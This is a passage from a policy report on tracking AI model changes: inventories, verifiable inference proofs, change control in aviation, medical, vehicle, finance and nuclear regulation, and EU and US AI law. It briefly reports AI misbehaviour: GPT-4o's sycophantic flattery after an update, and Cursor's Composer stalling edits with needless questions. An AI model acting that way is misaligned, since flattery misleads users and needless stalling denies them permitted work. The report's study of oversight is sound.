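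### Lists of parts and registries

A log protects whatever a provider enters, so the content of the entries matters as much as the log. Software companies already keep several kinds of inventory that could supply this content. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) describes a bill of materials as a machine-readable list of a system's components, with each one's version, supplier and dependencies. SPDX and CycloneDX are the two main formats, and both have added fields for AI models. A model registry stores successive versions of a model, while a co-versioning registry records which versions of the data, model, code and settings were used together.

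| Inventory | What it captures | What it usually omits |
|---|---|---|
| SPDX 3 | Components, suppliers and licences; for AI, also training information, known limitations and energy use | Which users received a version, and when |
| CycloneDX | Components and dependencies; for AI, also the model's task, design, datasets and test results | Which users received a version; the link between a quantised file and the data used to tune the quantisation |
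| Model registry | A model's versions and how each one was made | Router, filters and other software outside the model |
| Co-versioning registry | Combinations of data, model, code and settings, sometimes with the surrounding software | Individual answers and changes made by outside suppliers |

A model registry, for example, would have had no new entry for the caching bug in Claude Code, but a co-versioning registry that included ordinary software would have shown a new version of the program running with the same model. Only the logs could show which sessions the bug had affected.

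Lu and colleagues note that these inventories take work to maintain because AI systems change often. A bill of materials written by hand at launch would soon go out of date for a product like Cursor's, whose weights can change every five hours. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes automatically collecting fine-tuning, deployment and monitoring events in one tamper-evident ledger. The paper includes working code but leaves to future research whether auditors and regulators would use such a ledger and whether it would change what companies do.

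### What was logged and what was served

A signed, append-only log proves what a provider recorded, but it doesn't prove which model produced an answer. A provider could log one model's digest beside every answer while using a cheaper model, and every signature and inclusion proof would still verify. Black-box tests may detect such a substitution, but they give only statistical evidence. Verifiable inference aims to tie each answer to the model that computed it.

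One approach uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation is correct without revealing its secret inputs. The provider first publishes a commitment to its weights, which fixes them as a digest does. It then proves that those weights produce a given output from a given text. A customer can check the proof without seeing the weights.

zkLLM, a system from 2024, does this for language models, but it is slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured 33.6 seconds to prove a run of 1,024 tokens on a model with 7 billion parameters, 341 times as long as running the model normally. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports 388.3 seconds for a model of the same size. The two measurements may differ because of hardware and settings, so neither is a reliable price for a commercial service.

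Newer systems are much faster. *Sable* (2026) reports that proving takes zkLLM 30.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per parameter per token, and takes Sable between 0.48 and 0.75. If the time grows in proportion to parameters and tokens, 1,000 tokens on a 32-billion-parameter model would take zkLLM about 16 minutes and Sable 15 to 24 seconds. Part of the improvement comes from a faster chip, and Sable doesn't yet hide the weights. Another system, FlashProve, does hide them and needs 0.56 picoseconds per token for each parameter the model actually uses. Sable also reproduces every rounding step in the computation, whereas zkLLM approximates some of the functions.

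A provider can reduce the work further by proving only a random sample of answers. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the provider publishes a hash of its model and, with each answer, a commitment to the token scores behind it. Auditors then pick answers at random, and the provider has to prove how those scores compare with the published model's. Because the provider commits before it knows which answers the auditors will choose, it can't prepare honest scores only for those. If 3% of answers came from a smaller model, a random sample of 100 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

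*TOPLOC* (2025) describes a check that doesn't require a full proof. While the model runs, the provider saves a compressed fingerprint of its internal values, which takes 8 bytes per token instead of 8,192 for the full values. A checker with the same weights runs the text through the model again and compares the fingerprints, allowing for small rounding differences. This suits open-weight models. For a closed model, the provider would have to give a trusted auditor access to the weights.

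*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a method between these two. The provider puts the model's internal values in a Merkle tree, and the customer checks the values along a path through the network. This takes far less computation than proving the whole calculation, but it gives less assurance because an error outside that path could go unnoticed.

Trusted hardware replaces the mathematical proof with a chip's signature. The chip hashes the software it loads and signs a statement of which program ran on which inputs. The customer then compares the hash with the one the provider has published. The model runs only once, so this method should add far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof. The customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and anyone who extracted the chip's signing key could forge its statements.

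| Method | Reported cost | Cooperation needed from the provider |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 33.6 to 388.3 seconds per proof on a 7-billion-parameter model | Commit to the weights and compute a proof for each answer |
| *Sable* | 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds per parameter and token | The same, with weights that need not stay secret |
| *IMMACULATE* | About 1 KB of logged data per token, plus proofs for the sample | Publish a hash of the model, commit to the scores and answer random audits |
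| *TOPLOC* | 8 bytes per token, plus a second run by the checker | Save fingerprints and let the checker use the weights |
| Lightweight proofs | 5.8 milliseconds to commit; about 3.4 MB per proof | Commit to the weights and internal values, and reveal some of them |
| Trusted hardware | Depends on the chip and workload | Run the model on suitable chips and publish hashes of the software |

All of these methods need the provider's help, and most of them cover only the step from text to output. A proof that B produced an answer wouldn't show whether a search tool had returned a misleading page, or whether a filter had replaced the answer before the customer saw it. Trusted hardware could cover more of the configuration if the provider ran the router and filters on it too. The provider would then have to publish a new hash whenever it changed any of that software, and customers would need a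 way to find out what each change did.

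## How do regulated industries record changes?

Signatures and append-only logs protect a company's records, but the company still has to know which changes to record, who may approve them and how long to keep the evidence. Regulators of medical devices, aircraft, road vehicles, finance and nuclear power settled these questions long before chatbots. All five fields use some form of change control, a procedure for proposing, assessing, approving, testing and recording changes. They differ most in how much a company may change without asking a regulator.

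### Medical devices

Medical AI is the closest precedent. In the United States, a manufacturer normally has to go back to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This process suits devices that rarely change, such as hip implants, better than models that manufacturers want to retrain every few months. The FDA therefore accepts a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which describes future changes for the FDA to authorise in advance. A manufacturer with an authorised plan doesn't need a new application for each change the plan covers (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The FDA's current guidance on these plans is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

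Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan for AI-enabled device software* summarises the three parts of a plan. The description of modifications lists the planned changes. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them. The impact assessment weighs their benefits and risks.

The plan for a hypothetical tool that looks for skin cancer in photographs might allow the manufacturer to retrain the model every three months on new pictures from the same type of camera. The protocol might require each new version to find at least 90% of the cancers in a fixed test set, with no large drop for any skin tone, before the manufacturer could release it under the plan. A version for children would need a new application, however well it scored, because the plan doesn't cover children.

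The FDA asks manufacturers to compare each modified version with the device as it was before any of the planned changes. This catches gradual drift that comparing only consecutive versions would miss. Manufacturers must also consider the combined effect of all the modifications. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update is a good argument for that requirement, since each of its changes had looked beneficial on its own.

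An early example is Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff without specialist training take ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020, together with a plan for future modifications. The FDA's rule for this type of device requires a protocol that states how large a change must be to threaten safety or effectiveness, and sets tests and pass marks for smaller changes.

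A separate regulation, 21 CFR Part 11, covers the electronic records that the FDA requires companies to keep, which can include the test results behind a change. The company's software must keep a secure audit trail of the date and time anyone creates, changes or deletes an entry, and a correction must not hide the earlier entry. If an engineer enters a detection rate of 91% on Monday and changes it to 89% on Tuesday, an inspector must be able to see both figures. The FDA said in 2003 that it would use discretion in enforcing the audit-trail clause, so in practice the need for an audit trail depends largely on the other record-keeping rules that apply to a product.

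Hospitals can usually find out which software version they are running. FDA rules require stand-alone medical software to show its device identifier at start-up or through a menu. For downloaded software, the identifier includes the version number.

### Aircraft

The aviation industry keeps one history for each aircraft design and another for each aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves a type design, which consists of the drawings, specifications, materials and processes that define a model of aircraft. The type design also includes limits, such as how many flights a part can be used for. A design change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability or anything else that affects airworthiness. The manufacturer can approve minor changes using a method the FAA has accepted. All other changes are major and need the FAA's approval.

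The second history begins when an aircraft enters service. After each repair or alteration, a mechanic describes the work, dates the entry and signs it with a certificate number. When the FAA finds an unsafe condition that probably exists in other aircraft of the same design, it issues an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, repair or replace something. The directive lists the models it covers and often a range of serial numbers. The owner must record how and when the aircraft met each directive, and when the next action is due.

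With both histories, an investigator can work out what an aircraft consisted of on a given day by starting with the type design and adding the changes in the aircraft's logs. The FAA's general operating rules limit paperwork by letting an owner discard a routine maintenance entry after a year, or sooner if later work supersedes it. Records of the aircraft's current state, such as its total flying time, its major alterations and the status of directives and life-limited parts, go with the aircraft at each sale.

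### Road vehicles

Car manufacturers now change vehicles they have already sold by sending them software. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) governs these updates in countries that apply it, and the European Union has made it part of whole-vehicle approval, according to EUR-Lex. All new types of car needed to comply from July 2024, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a page from the Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority. The agency examines vehicles and the manufacturer's management system, and interviews the manufacturer's staff. A manufacturer that passes gets a certificate valid for up to three years.

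The rules treat a change of configuration parameters as a software update, so altering a setting counts even if the code stays the same. For every update, the UN (2021) requires the manufacturer to record:

- the configuration of the affected approved systems before and after, with hardware and software versions
- the purpose of the update and the functions it may affect
- whether it affects any approved feature, and whether the manufacturer sought approval
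- which vehicles it is for, and whether their last known configuration is compatible
- confirmation that the update passed its tests.

The manufacturer must also assess whether its earlier test results still apply to the vehicle after the update. AI providers rarely publish whether earlier test results still apply to an updated model, although this is the information an auditor most needs. The manufacturer must keep the material it showed inspectors for at least ten years after production of the vehicle type ends. It must also be able to tell the vehicle's user, before an update runs, what the update is for and what it will change.

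A software identification number called the RXSWIN links a particular car to these records. Each RXSWIN covers all the software relevant to one regulation. UL, a testing company, gives the example of steering, which falls under UN Regulation 79, so its identifier begins "RX79". An inspector can read the number through the standard diagnostic port and look it up in the manufacturer's register. The register lists every relevant piece of software with its version and a check value such as a hash.

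UL advises manufacturers to use a different RXSWIN for each software version, but the 2021 text requires a new number only when a change leads to a new or extended approval. A manufacturer could therefore fix a minor steering bug without changing the number, and the RXSWIN would then work more like an alias than a snapshot. The register would still contain both software versions, but an investigator would have to check which one the car had.

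GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* records that the UN's World Forum for vehicle regulations has since adopted amendments on how manufacturers use the number. Some of the difficulties are administrative. Germany reported a case that was harder to enforce because one country's authority had certified the manufacturer's update system and another's had approved the vehicle. It proposed that a single authority do both. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom replied that this would have huge consequences for manufacturers that deal with several authorities.

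### Finance

American banks use statistical models to price loans and estimate losses. From 2011, the main guidance on these models was a letter known as SR 11-7, which called for an inventory of models in use, in development or recently retired. On 17 April 2026, three agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new version describes an inventory of models in development or in use as common practice, but leaves out recently retired ones. Someone who wants to know why a bank refused a loan three years ago may need a model the bank has since retired.

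The new guidance still recommends that banks validate a model, generally before its first use, and keep adequate documentation. It also recommends "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent of the developers and have enough standing to get a model changed. These recommendations aren't enforceable. The agencies say they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from them, though they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance covers credit-scoring formulas, for example, but excludes generative and agentic AI, including bank chatbots that use it, because the agencies consider the technology too new and fast-moving. KPMG (2026) reports that the agencies plan to ask for information about such systems.

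European rules for trading algorithms are much more specific. RTS 6, a technical standard under the EU's MiFID II law on financial markets, requires an investment firm to record every material change to its trading software, including when the change was made, what it was, who made it and who approved it. Someone designated by senior management must authorise each new algorithm or substantial update. When the firm reports a transaction to its regulator, it must identify the algorithm that made the decision by a code, which it can never reuse for a different algorithm. A supervisor can use this code to trace a suspicious trade to the algorithm behind it.

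In 2012, a technician at the American broker Knight Capital copied new trading code to seven of the company's eight servers and missed the last one, where the rollout reactivated an obsolete function. Knight lost about $460 million in 45 minutes. While trying to stop the losses, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made the problem worse. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Knight had no written procedure that required a second technician to check the installation. A record that the new version "went live" would have been true of only seven of the eight servers, and an inspector who checked one at random would probably have found nothing wrong.

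SEC Rule 17a-4 governs how American brokers store their records. For years, it required them to keep electronic records in a form that nobody could erase or overwrite. Since 2023, brokers have been able to use an audit trail instead, provided that it shows every change and deletion, with the time and, where applicable, the person responsible. Someone must also be able to recreate the original record from the trail. The rule follows the same principle as Part 11, but this last requirement adds an explicit test of whether the trail is good enough.

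### Nuclear power

Nuclear plant operators make many changes over a plant's life, from installing new pumps to revising procedures, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) would be overwhelmed if it had to approve them all. A federal regulation, *Changes, tests, and experiments* (10 CFR 50.59, online in the eCFR), determines which changes need NRC approval.

The rule compares each change with the plant's safety analysis report, a long document that describes the plant, the accidents its designers considered and the calculations showing that the plant can cope with them. The plant's operator first asks whether a change affects a design function, the way the plant performs or controls that function, or an evaluation showing that it works. A new coat of paint in the canteen would not. If the change does, the operator has to check it against eight criteria. The operator needs the NRC's prior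 approval, in the form of a licence amendment, if the change would:

- cause more than a minimal increase in how often an accident occurs, how likely important equipment is to malfunction, or how bad the consequences of either would be (four criteria)
- make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new kind of result (two criteria)
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material
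- depart from the method of calculation used in the safety analysis.

The operator also needs an amendment if the change would alter the technical specifications in its licence. If none of this applies, the operator can go ahead but must write down why the change didn't need approval. It must keep records of changes to the plant until the licence ends, and records of procedures and tests for five years. At least every 24 months, it sends the NRC a short description of the changes with a summary of each evaluation.

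Few rules require companies to record why they consider a change unimportant. For an AI provider, such a record would be a note explaining why a new system prompt didn't need another round of safety tests. OpenAI's system card for the August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 contains a few such explanations for the tests the company skipped.

The NRC is now trying to loosen the rule. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul, Bundling Decades of Modernization Into One* describes a proposal of 1 July 2026 that would let operators use risk estimates, such as the yearly frequency of reactor core damage, to show that a change has only a minimal effect. Operators could also switch to some new calculation methods without prior approval if they used an NRC-approved checking programme. The NRC would then review the process for establishing that a method is credible instead of reviewing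 each method, which is close to the idea behind a PCCP. A second proposal, reported in gHale's *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (2026), would reduce routine reporting and record-keeping.

### The common pattern

| Regime | What triggers a record | Who approves | What the company must keep | How to tell which version is in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical AI (US) | A change to the device | The FDA approves the plan, then the manufacturer approves each change it covers | The plan, test results and an audit trail | Identifier that the software displays |
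| Aircraft (US) | A design change, repair, alteration or directive | The FAA for major design changes; a certified mechanic signs off ordinary maintenance | The type design, signed entries and the aircraft's current status | Serial number and logs |
| Road vehicles (UN) | Every software update | The approval authority if the update affects an approved feature, otherwise the manufacturer | Configuration before and after, purpose, tests and target vehicles | RXSWIN or software version, through the diagnostic port |
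| Trading algorithms (EU) | A material change to the software | A designated person at the firm | Time and nature of the change, its author and its approver | Algorithm code in transaction reports |
| Bank models (US) | Left to the bank | The bank | An inventory and documentation, as good practice only | No standard identifier |
| Nuclear plants (US) | A change to the plant or procedures in the safety report, or a new test | The operator, or the NRC if the change meets a criterion | A description and written reasons | The plant's updated safety report and change records |

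All of these regimes except the bank guidance start from a known baseline and record changes to it. They let companies approve changes below some threshold themselves, because regulators couldn't keep up otherwise. The rules for aviation, road vehicles and EU trading also make it possible to trace a single event, such as a crash or a trade, to the version involved.

In most rows of the table, the company that wants to make a change decides whether the change is big enough to need outside approval, which gives it room to mislead its regulator.

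### Do the records work?

Nobody can run the same airline with and without its maintenance records, so the evidence comes mainly from investigations after something has gone wrong.

On 19 July 1989, an engine on a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart and cut the lines to the aircraft's controls. The crew crash-landed at Sioux City, Iowa, and 112 of the 296 people on board died. About three months later, farmers near Alta, Iowa, found the main pieces of the broken fan disk, a large titanium part at the front of the engine. The National Transportation Safety Board used the disk's serial number to trace its records back to the making of the metal in 1971. The records showed that the disk had been through 15,503 take-off and landing cycles, and that United had last inspected it 760 flights before the crash. Investigators concluded from the growth of the crack in the disk that it was already large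 enough to find at that inspection.

Investigators could also use the records of the metal to look for other disks from the same batch, which might have had the same defect. Without the records, the metallurgists would still have found the crack, but they couldn't have connected it with a missed inspection or other aircraft.

The records had faults too. The manufacturer's papers from 1971 listed two disks with the same serial number, and investigators couldn't fully explain the discrepancy 18 years later. A serial number is useful only if the manufacturer gives it to just one part. OpenAI created a similar ambiguity when it used the name GPT-5.6 Sol for two models.

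At the San Onofre nuclear plant in California, a change failed even though the company kept the required records. The plant's operator, Southern California Edison, replaced its steam generators, in which water from the reactor flows through thousands of thin tubes and boils a separate supply of water. The new generators differed from the old ones, but Edison concluded under 50.59 that it could install them without the NRC's full review. One of them leaked in January 2012. The new generators had run for the equivalent of about 1 year at full power in one unit and 1.7 years in the other, according to the NRC's *SONGS Steam Generator Tube Degradation*. The NRC blamed vibration caused by the design changes, and Edison closed the plant permanently in 2013.

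NRC inspectors had inspected the replacement in 2009. The agency's inspector general reviewed the matter in *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process To Replace* (2014) and found that the inspectors had missed an opportunity to notice the design changes, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC overlooked San Onofre steam generator problem*. A former NRC official told the inspector general that a licence amendment might have exposed the flaw, Utility Dive reported.

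This is plausible but uncertain. Electricity Forum's *Southern California Edison receives nuclear inspection report* cites an NRC report, written after the leak, which found that Edison had reviewed the design changes properly under 50.59. The manufacturer's computer model had badly underestimated the speed of the steam around the tubes, and reviewers who relied on it might have made the same mistake. The NRC (2015) later identified 17 improvements to its own work, including better assurance that plants comply with 50.59.

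At San Onofre, Edison wrote down its reasons for a decision that was wrong. The record later helped investigators criticise the decision, but having to write it did not prevent the mistake. An AI provider that explains in writing why an update needs no new tests could be wrong in the same way.

Records can also miss important events. Since 2021, the SEC has fined dozens of financial firms because their staff discussed business on their own phones, using text messages and apps such as WhatsApp. The firms' archives may have met every technical requirement of Rule 17a-4, but they did not contain these messages.

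### How far the analogy goes

These regimes depend on a specification, changes slow enough for people to review, and parts that engineers can examine separately. AI models meet these conditions poorly, to varying degrees.

Without a safety analysis report, most of the questions in 50.59 have no clear answer. One is whether a change makes possible a type of accident that nobody has evaluated. If OpenAI had considered this before it added users' ratings to GPT-4o's reward, someone might have thought of flattery, but they might equally have answered no, because there was no agreed list of failures to compare with. A system card could become part of a baseline for AI models, but it mostly contains test scores, without limits on how much worse each may get.

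It is hard to write a specification for a general chatbot, which has no single purpose. The FDA can approve a plan for the skin-cancer tool because it is clear what the tool is for and what counts as a miss. Similarly, a hospital that uses a chatbot only to draft discharge letters could collect 500 past cases, set a rule that no letter may leave out a medicine, and test each new version on those cases before switching. Change control based on a specification may therefore suit deployers better than providers, as long as the provider lets deployers keep the old version until they finish testing.

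Frequent updates are harder to approve than to record. At Cursor's fastest pace, a 24-month report like those used in the nuclear industry would have to cover about 3,500 versions of Composer, but software could produce the entries. If each version took one working day to review, about seven full-time reviewers could cover a year's versions, which is affordable for a large company. But each review would finish after the next version was due, so Cursor would have to slow down or get the update procedure approved in advance. A PCCP allows such advance approval, and the EU AI Act has a similar provision for changes that a provider determines beforehand.

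How well advance approval works depends on the tests in the plan. Cursor already had a suite of tests when Composer began asking questions to avoid risky edits, but staff noticed the problem through monitoring. A plan for a fast-changing model would need to specify what the company monitors after release and what result would make it return to an earlier version.

Maintenance logs assume that parts can be separated, which isn't true of a model's weights. Investigators could trace the DC-10's crash to one disk and look for others like it, but retraining can change all of a model's weights together, and nobody can isolate a faulty one. The system prompt, filters, router and serving software are easier to handle because they are separate items, but their effects still interact. A filter that worked well with one model may miss output that the next model phrases differently, so a part can stop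 doing its job even if its part number hasn't changed. The FDA's requirement to assess changes together is therefore more useful here than a maintenance log's part-by-part reasoning.

Many other features carry over easily. Providers can record a configuration before and after a change, give the reason and the approver, and keep old entries visible when they correct them. They can also return an exact version identifier with each answer, as OpenAI did for some older aliases. The identifier would serve the same purpose as the car's diagnostic port. Notices like airworthiness directives would be useful for open-weight models. A company that hosts its own model can withdraw a faulty version from all its users at once, but a developer whose weights are on thousands of other people's computers can only warn them, and the warning helps only if they know which version they have.

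Change control also tends to start with someone proposing a change, so it doesn't help with accidental changes, such as when OpenAI shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time. The vehicle regulation partly addresses this by requiring manufacturers to be able to check that the software on a component matches what the register lists for its RXSWIN. An AI provider could run the same comparison on every server every few minutes. A mismatch would reveal either an unapproved change or, as at Knight Capital, a server that had missed an approved one.

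## What does AI law require when a model changes?

AI law is much newer than the rules for aircraft and nuclear plants, which grew out of decades of experience. The most detailed example is the European Union's AI Act, whose central idea comes from EU product safety law. Under that law, a product that changes enough after it goes on sale counts as a new product and must be assessed again.

The Act applies this idea only to high-risk systems. These include AI with a safety function in certain regulated products, such as some medical devices, and AI intended for sensitive uses such as hiring, education or law enforcement. General-purpose models, like the ones behind ChatGPT, fall under separate, lighter rules. The sycophantic GPT-4o update and the edits to Grok's prompt would probably not have required a reassessment, because OpenAI and xAI offered ChatGPT and Grok as general assistants.

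The EU planned to apply most of the high-risk duties from August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the old deadline, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). An updated timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) shows that standards bodies had published one of the missing standards, on quality management, by late October.

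### When a changed system counts as a new one

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, gives the definition of a substantial modification. A change qualifies if it meets three conditions:

- It comes after the system has gone on the market or into service.
- The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, the process of showing that the system meets the Act's requirements.
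- It affects whether the system meets those requirements, or it alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, even if the system stays with the same deployer.

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think tank's analysis, applies the definition to the example of a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer's HR department starts using it to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance data and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. These changes are likely to count as substantial, and the retailer, previously a deployer, would then take on a provider's legal duties. Other changes are harder to classify. The department might retrain the tool on the last 12 months of applications, or lower the cut-off for the shortlist in the vendor's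 own settings. The vendor might replace the underlying language model, which could change the tool's accuracy for every applicant without the retailer doing anything.

The second condition gives providers a lot of control, because a provider that describes many future changes in its first assessment will have fewer substantial modifications later. The European Commission's *Article 43*, a web page that still shows the text from before the 2026 amendments, contains a related exception for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The Commission's *Recital 128* describes this learning as automatic adaptation, so the exception may not cover a model that engineers retrain by hand each month. The provider could still rely on the definition of substantial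 modification if its first assessment had planned for monthly retraining. The result would be much like the change plans that the FDA authorises for medical AI.

A provider is still responsible if a planned change makes its system perform badly. The Act requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, and a provider that has reason to think its system no longer complies must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it.

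For hiring tools and most other sensitive uses, the provider carries out the conformity assessment without an outside body. The provider therefore decides both whether a change is substantial and, if it is, whether the new version passes.

### Documents and logs

The provider of a high-risk system must keep its technical documentation up to date, whether or not a change is substantial. Under Annex IV of the Act, the documentation must include the system's version, how that version relates to earlier ones, and a description of relevant changes over the system's life. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring a change log, although a provider could omit an edit it considers too trivial to be "relevant".

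The provider must keep the documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. If the provider changes the system in the ninth year, it may have to keep the documents about that change for only one more year, unless the change is substantial and starts a new period. Under the UN vehicle regulation, the ten years start at the end of production, which avoids this problem.

High-risk systems must also be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs should help to identify situations that may present a risk or lead to a substantial modification. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the Act requires the logs to record at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The list doesn't include the model version. A regulator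 could argue that the general traceability requirement covers it, but a provider could record every item on the list and still be unable to tell an investigator which version made a match.

Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, especially data protection laws, provide otherwise. Suppose a hiring tool rejects a woman in January 2028, and she learns in September that it may have treated older applicants unfairly. The provider would still have documents describing each version of the tool, but it could lawfully have deleted the January log in July. An investigator might then know which versions existed that winter but not which one rejected her. If the tool ran on another company's language model, the provider might never have controlled the most useful log.

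### After a serious incident

Article 73 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of fundamental rights. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, according to the law firm Freshfields. These are maximums, and the first report may be incomplete.

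The provider must also investigate without delay. According to the text on Springlex, the investigation includes corrective action, but the provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This clause protects the kind of evidence that OpenAI's emergency edit to GPT-4o's system prompt could have obscured. A provider of a high-risk system in the same position could send a short report and then make the edit, because the clause doesn't require it to wait for permission. The clause does not explicitly require the provider to save a copy of the old system, though a complete copy would be the best way to preserve the evidence.

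Article 73's duty to report serious incidents has applied since 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 73*), as the Omnibus postponed other parts of the Act but not this one. For now it probably covers few systems, if any, because the rules that decide which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office (European Commission, 2025, draft guidance).

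### General-purpose models

The EU AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025. Providers must keep technical documentation for each model up to date and give information to companies that build on it. Many follow a voluntary Code of Practice, which includes a standard Model Documentation Form. Companies that sign the Code's transparency chapter agree to revise the form when they update a model and to keep earlier versions for ten years after the model goes on the market. An investigator with those forms could compare the provider's descriptions of the model before and after an update. However, the forms describe the model and would not reveal a change to ChatGPT's system prompt or router.

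Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model remains the same model when its provider trains it further. The May and June versions of GPT-5.5 Instant would therefore probably count as one model with revised documentation, even though some of its safety scores changed substantially.

The guidelines have a different test for a company that modifies someone else's model. It becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, as CERRE summarises the rule. As a rough indicator, the Commission asks whether the company used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original:

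C(modification) > C(original) / 3

If the original model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, the threshold is 10²⁵. A hospital supplier that fine-tuned the model with 10²¹ operations would use one ten-thousandth of that amount. Computing power is easy to measure but a poor guide to behaviour. Kaplan's experiment with harmful medical advice shows that fine-tuning can substantially change a model's answers, and a supplier could do the same to a large model while staying far below the threshold.

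The Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) has examined a more direct approach, measuring how much a modified model's behaviour has changed. Its report discusses comparing the original and modified models' capabilities or their answers to individual questions, and using proxies based on how the company altered the model. Measuring behaviour would be fairer to a company that used a lot of computing power but barely changed how the model behaves, though the result would depend on which questions the testers chose.

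### The United States

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model "or a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report, which can be a system card, includes the release date and intended uses, and large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments.

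SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified". Instead, large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a modification requires a new report. This makes their criteria public, but if two companies made the same change, only one might have to report it. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, and it is due to take effect in January 2027.

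The 2023 AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, is voluntary guidance. It recommends keeping an inventory of AI systems and having a plan to monitor them after deployment that covers incident response and change management. It doesn't define when a changed model becomes a new one.

Government agencies may need stricter rules because changing a model can change how an agency treats the public. Federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 as high-impact. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes that agencies keep a "Model and System Dossier" on every AI system used in an official action. The dossier would record the system's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions, and would become part of the administrative record that courts examine when someone challenges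 a decision.

Caputo would also require a new public process when a model update effectively amends the rule the model applies. Suppose a benefits agency uses a model to decide which claimants need a medical examination, and an update doubles the number it selects. The regulation is unchanged, but claimants face a stricter test. Under this proposal, courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems properly. Caputo expects this to save work because one audit can support many decisions. How much work it saves would depend on how long the audited version stayed in use.

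### The thresholds compared

| Threshold | Whom it covers | What happens above it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial modification (EU) | Anyone who changes a high-risk system | New conformity assessment | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Significant change in design (EU) | Operators of high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start | The system loses its exemption | The same dates |
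| Significant change to a general-purpose model (EU) | Companies that modify another company's model | The modifier takes on a provider's duties | In guidelines since July 2025 |
| Substantially modified version (California) | Developers of frontier models | New transparency report | Took effect in January 2026 |
| Material model change | US government agencies | New public process | Proposal by Caputo |

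A single update could therefore be significant under one of these tests and not under another.

### Three changes to a hiring tool

Suppose a vendor starts selling an EU hiring tool in 2028 that runs on a frontier model from a large American developer. The vendor edits the tool's system prompt to make the model favour applicants with recent work experience. The developer repeats post-training on its model every month. Later, the developer adds a router that sends easier requests to a smaller model.

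| Change | The tool's duties under the AI Act | The model's duties under the AI Act | The developer's duties under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt edit | Update the documentation if the change is relevant; reassess if it was unplanned and affects compliance | None, because the model is the same | None |
| Monthly post-training | The same test, with no reassessment if the plan covered the update | Update the model's documentation | New report if the developer considers the model substantially modified |
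| New router | The same test, with a stronger case for reassessment | Probably none if both models already have documentation | Probably none if the developer has already reported on both models |

The prompt edit is technically the smallest of the three changes, but it could put parents returning from leave at a disadvantage. If it did, the edit could affect the tool's compliance and require a reassessment. An edit that only made the model use British spelling would do neither. CERRE includes revised system prompts, new filters, new tools and different arrangements for human oversight among the changes that can alter a system's risks.

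The monthly update is the easiest to plan for. The vendor could state in its first assessment that it will accept new versions of the model that pass a fixed set of tests. A version that failed them would be outside the plan.

The router is the change most likely to count as substantial. The Commission's recital gives a new software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance, and a model the vendor had never assessed would now rank some applicants. If the developer introduced the router as an A/B test, it would be unclear whether the test was research or the deployment of a modified system. The Act exempts research and development before release, but not testing in real-world conditions.

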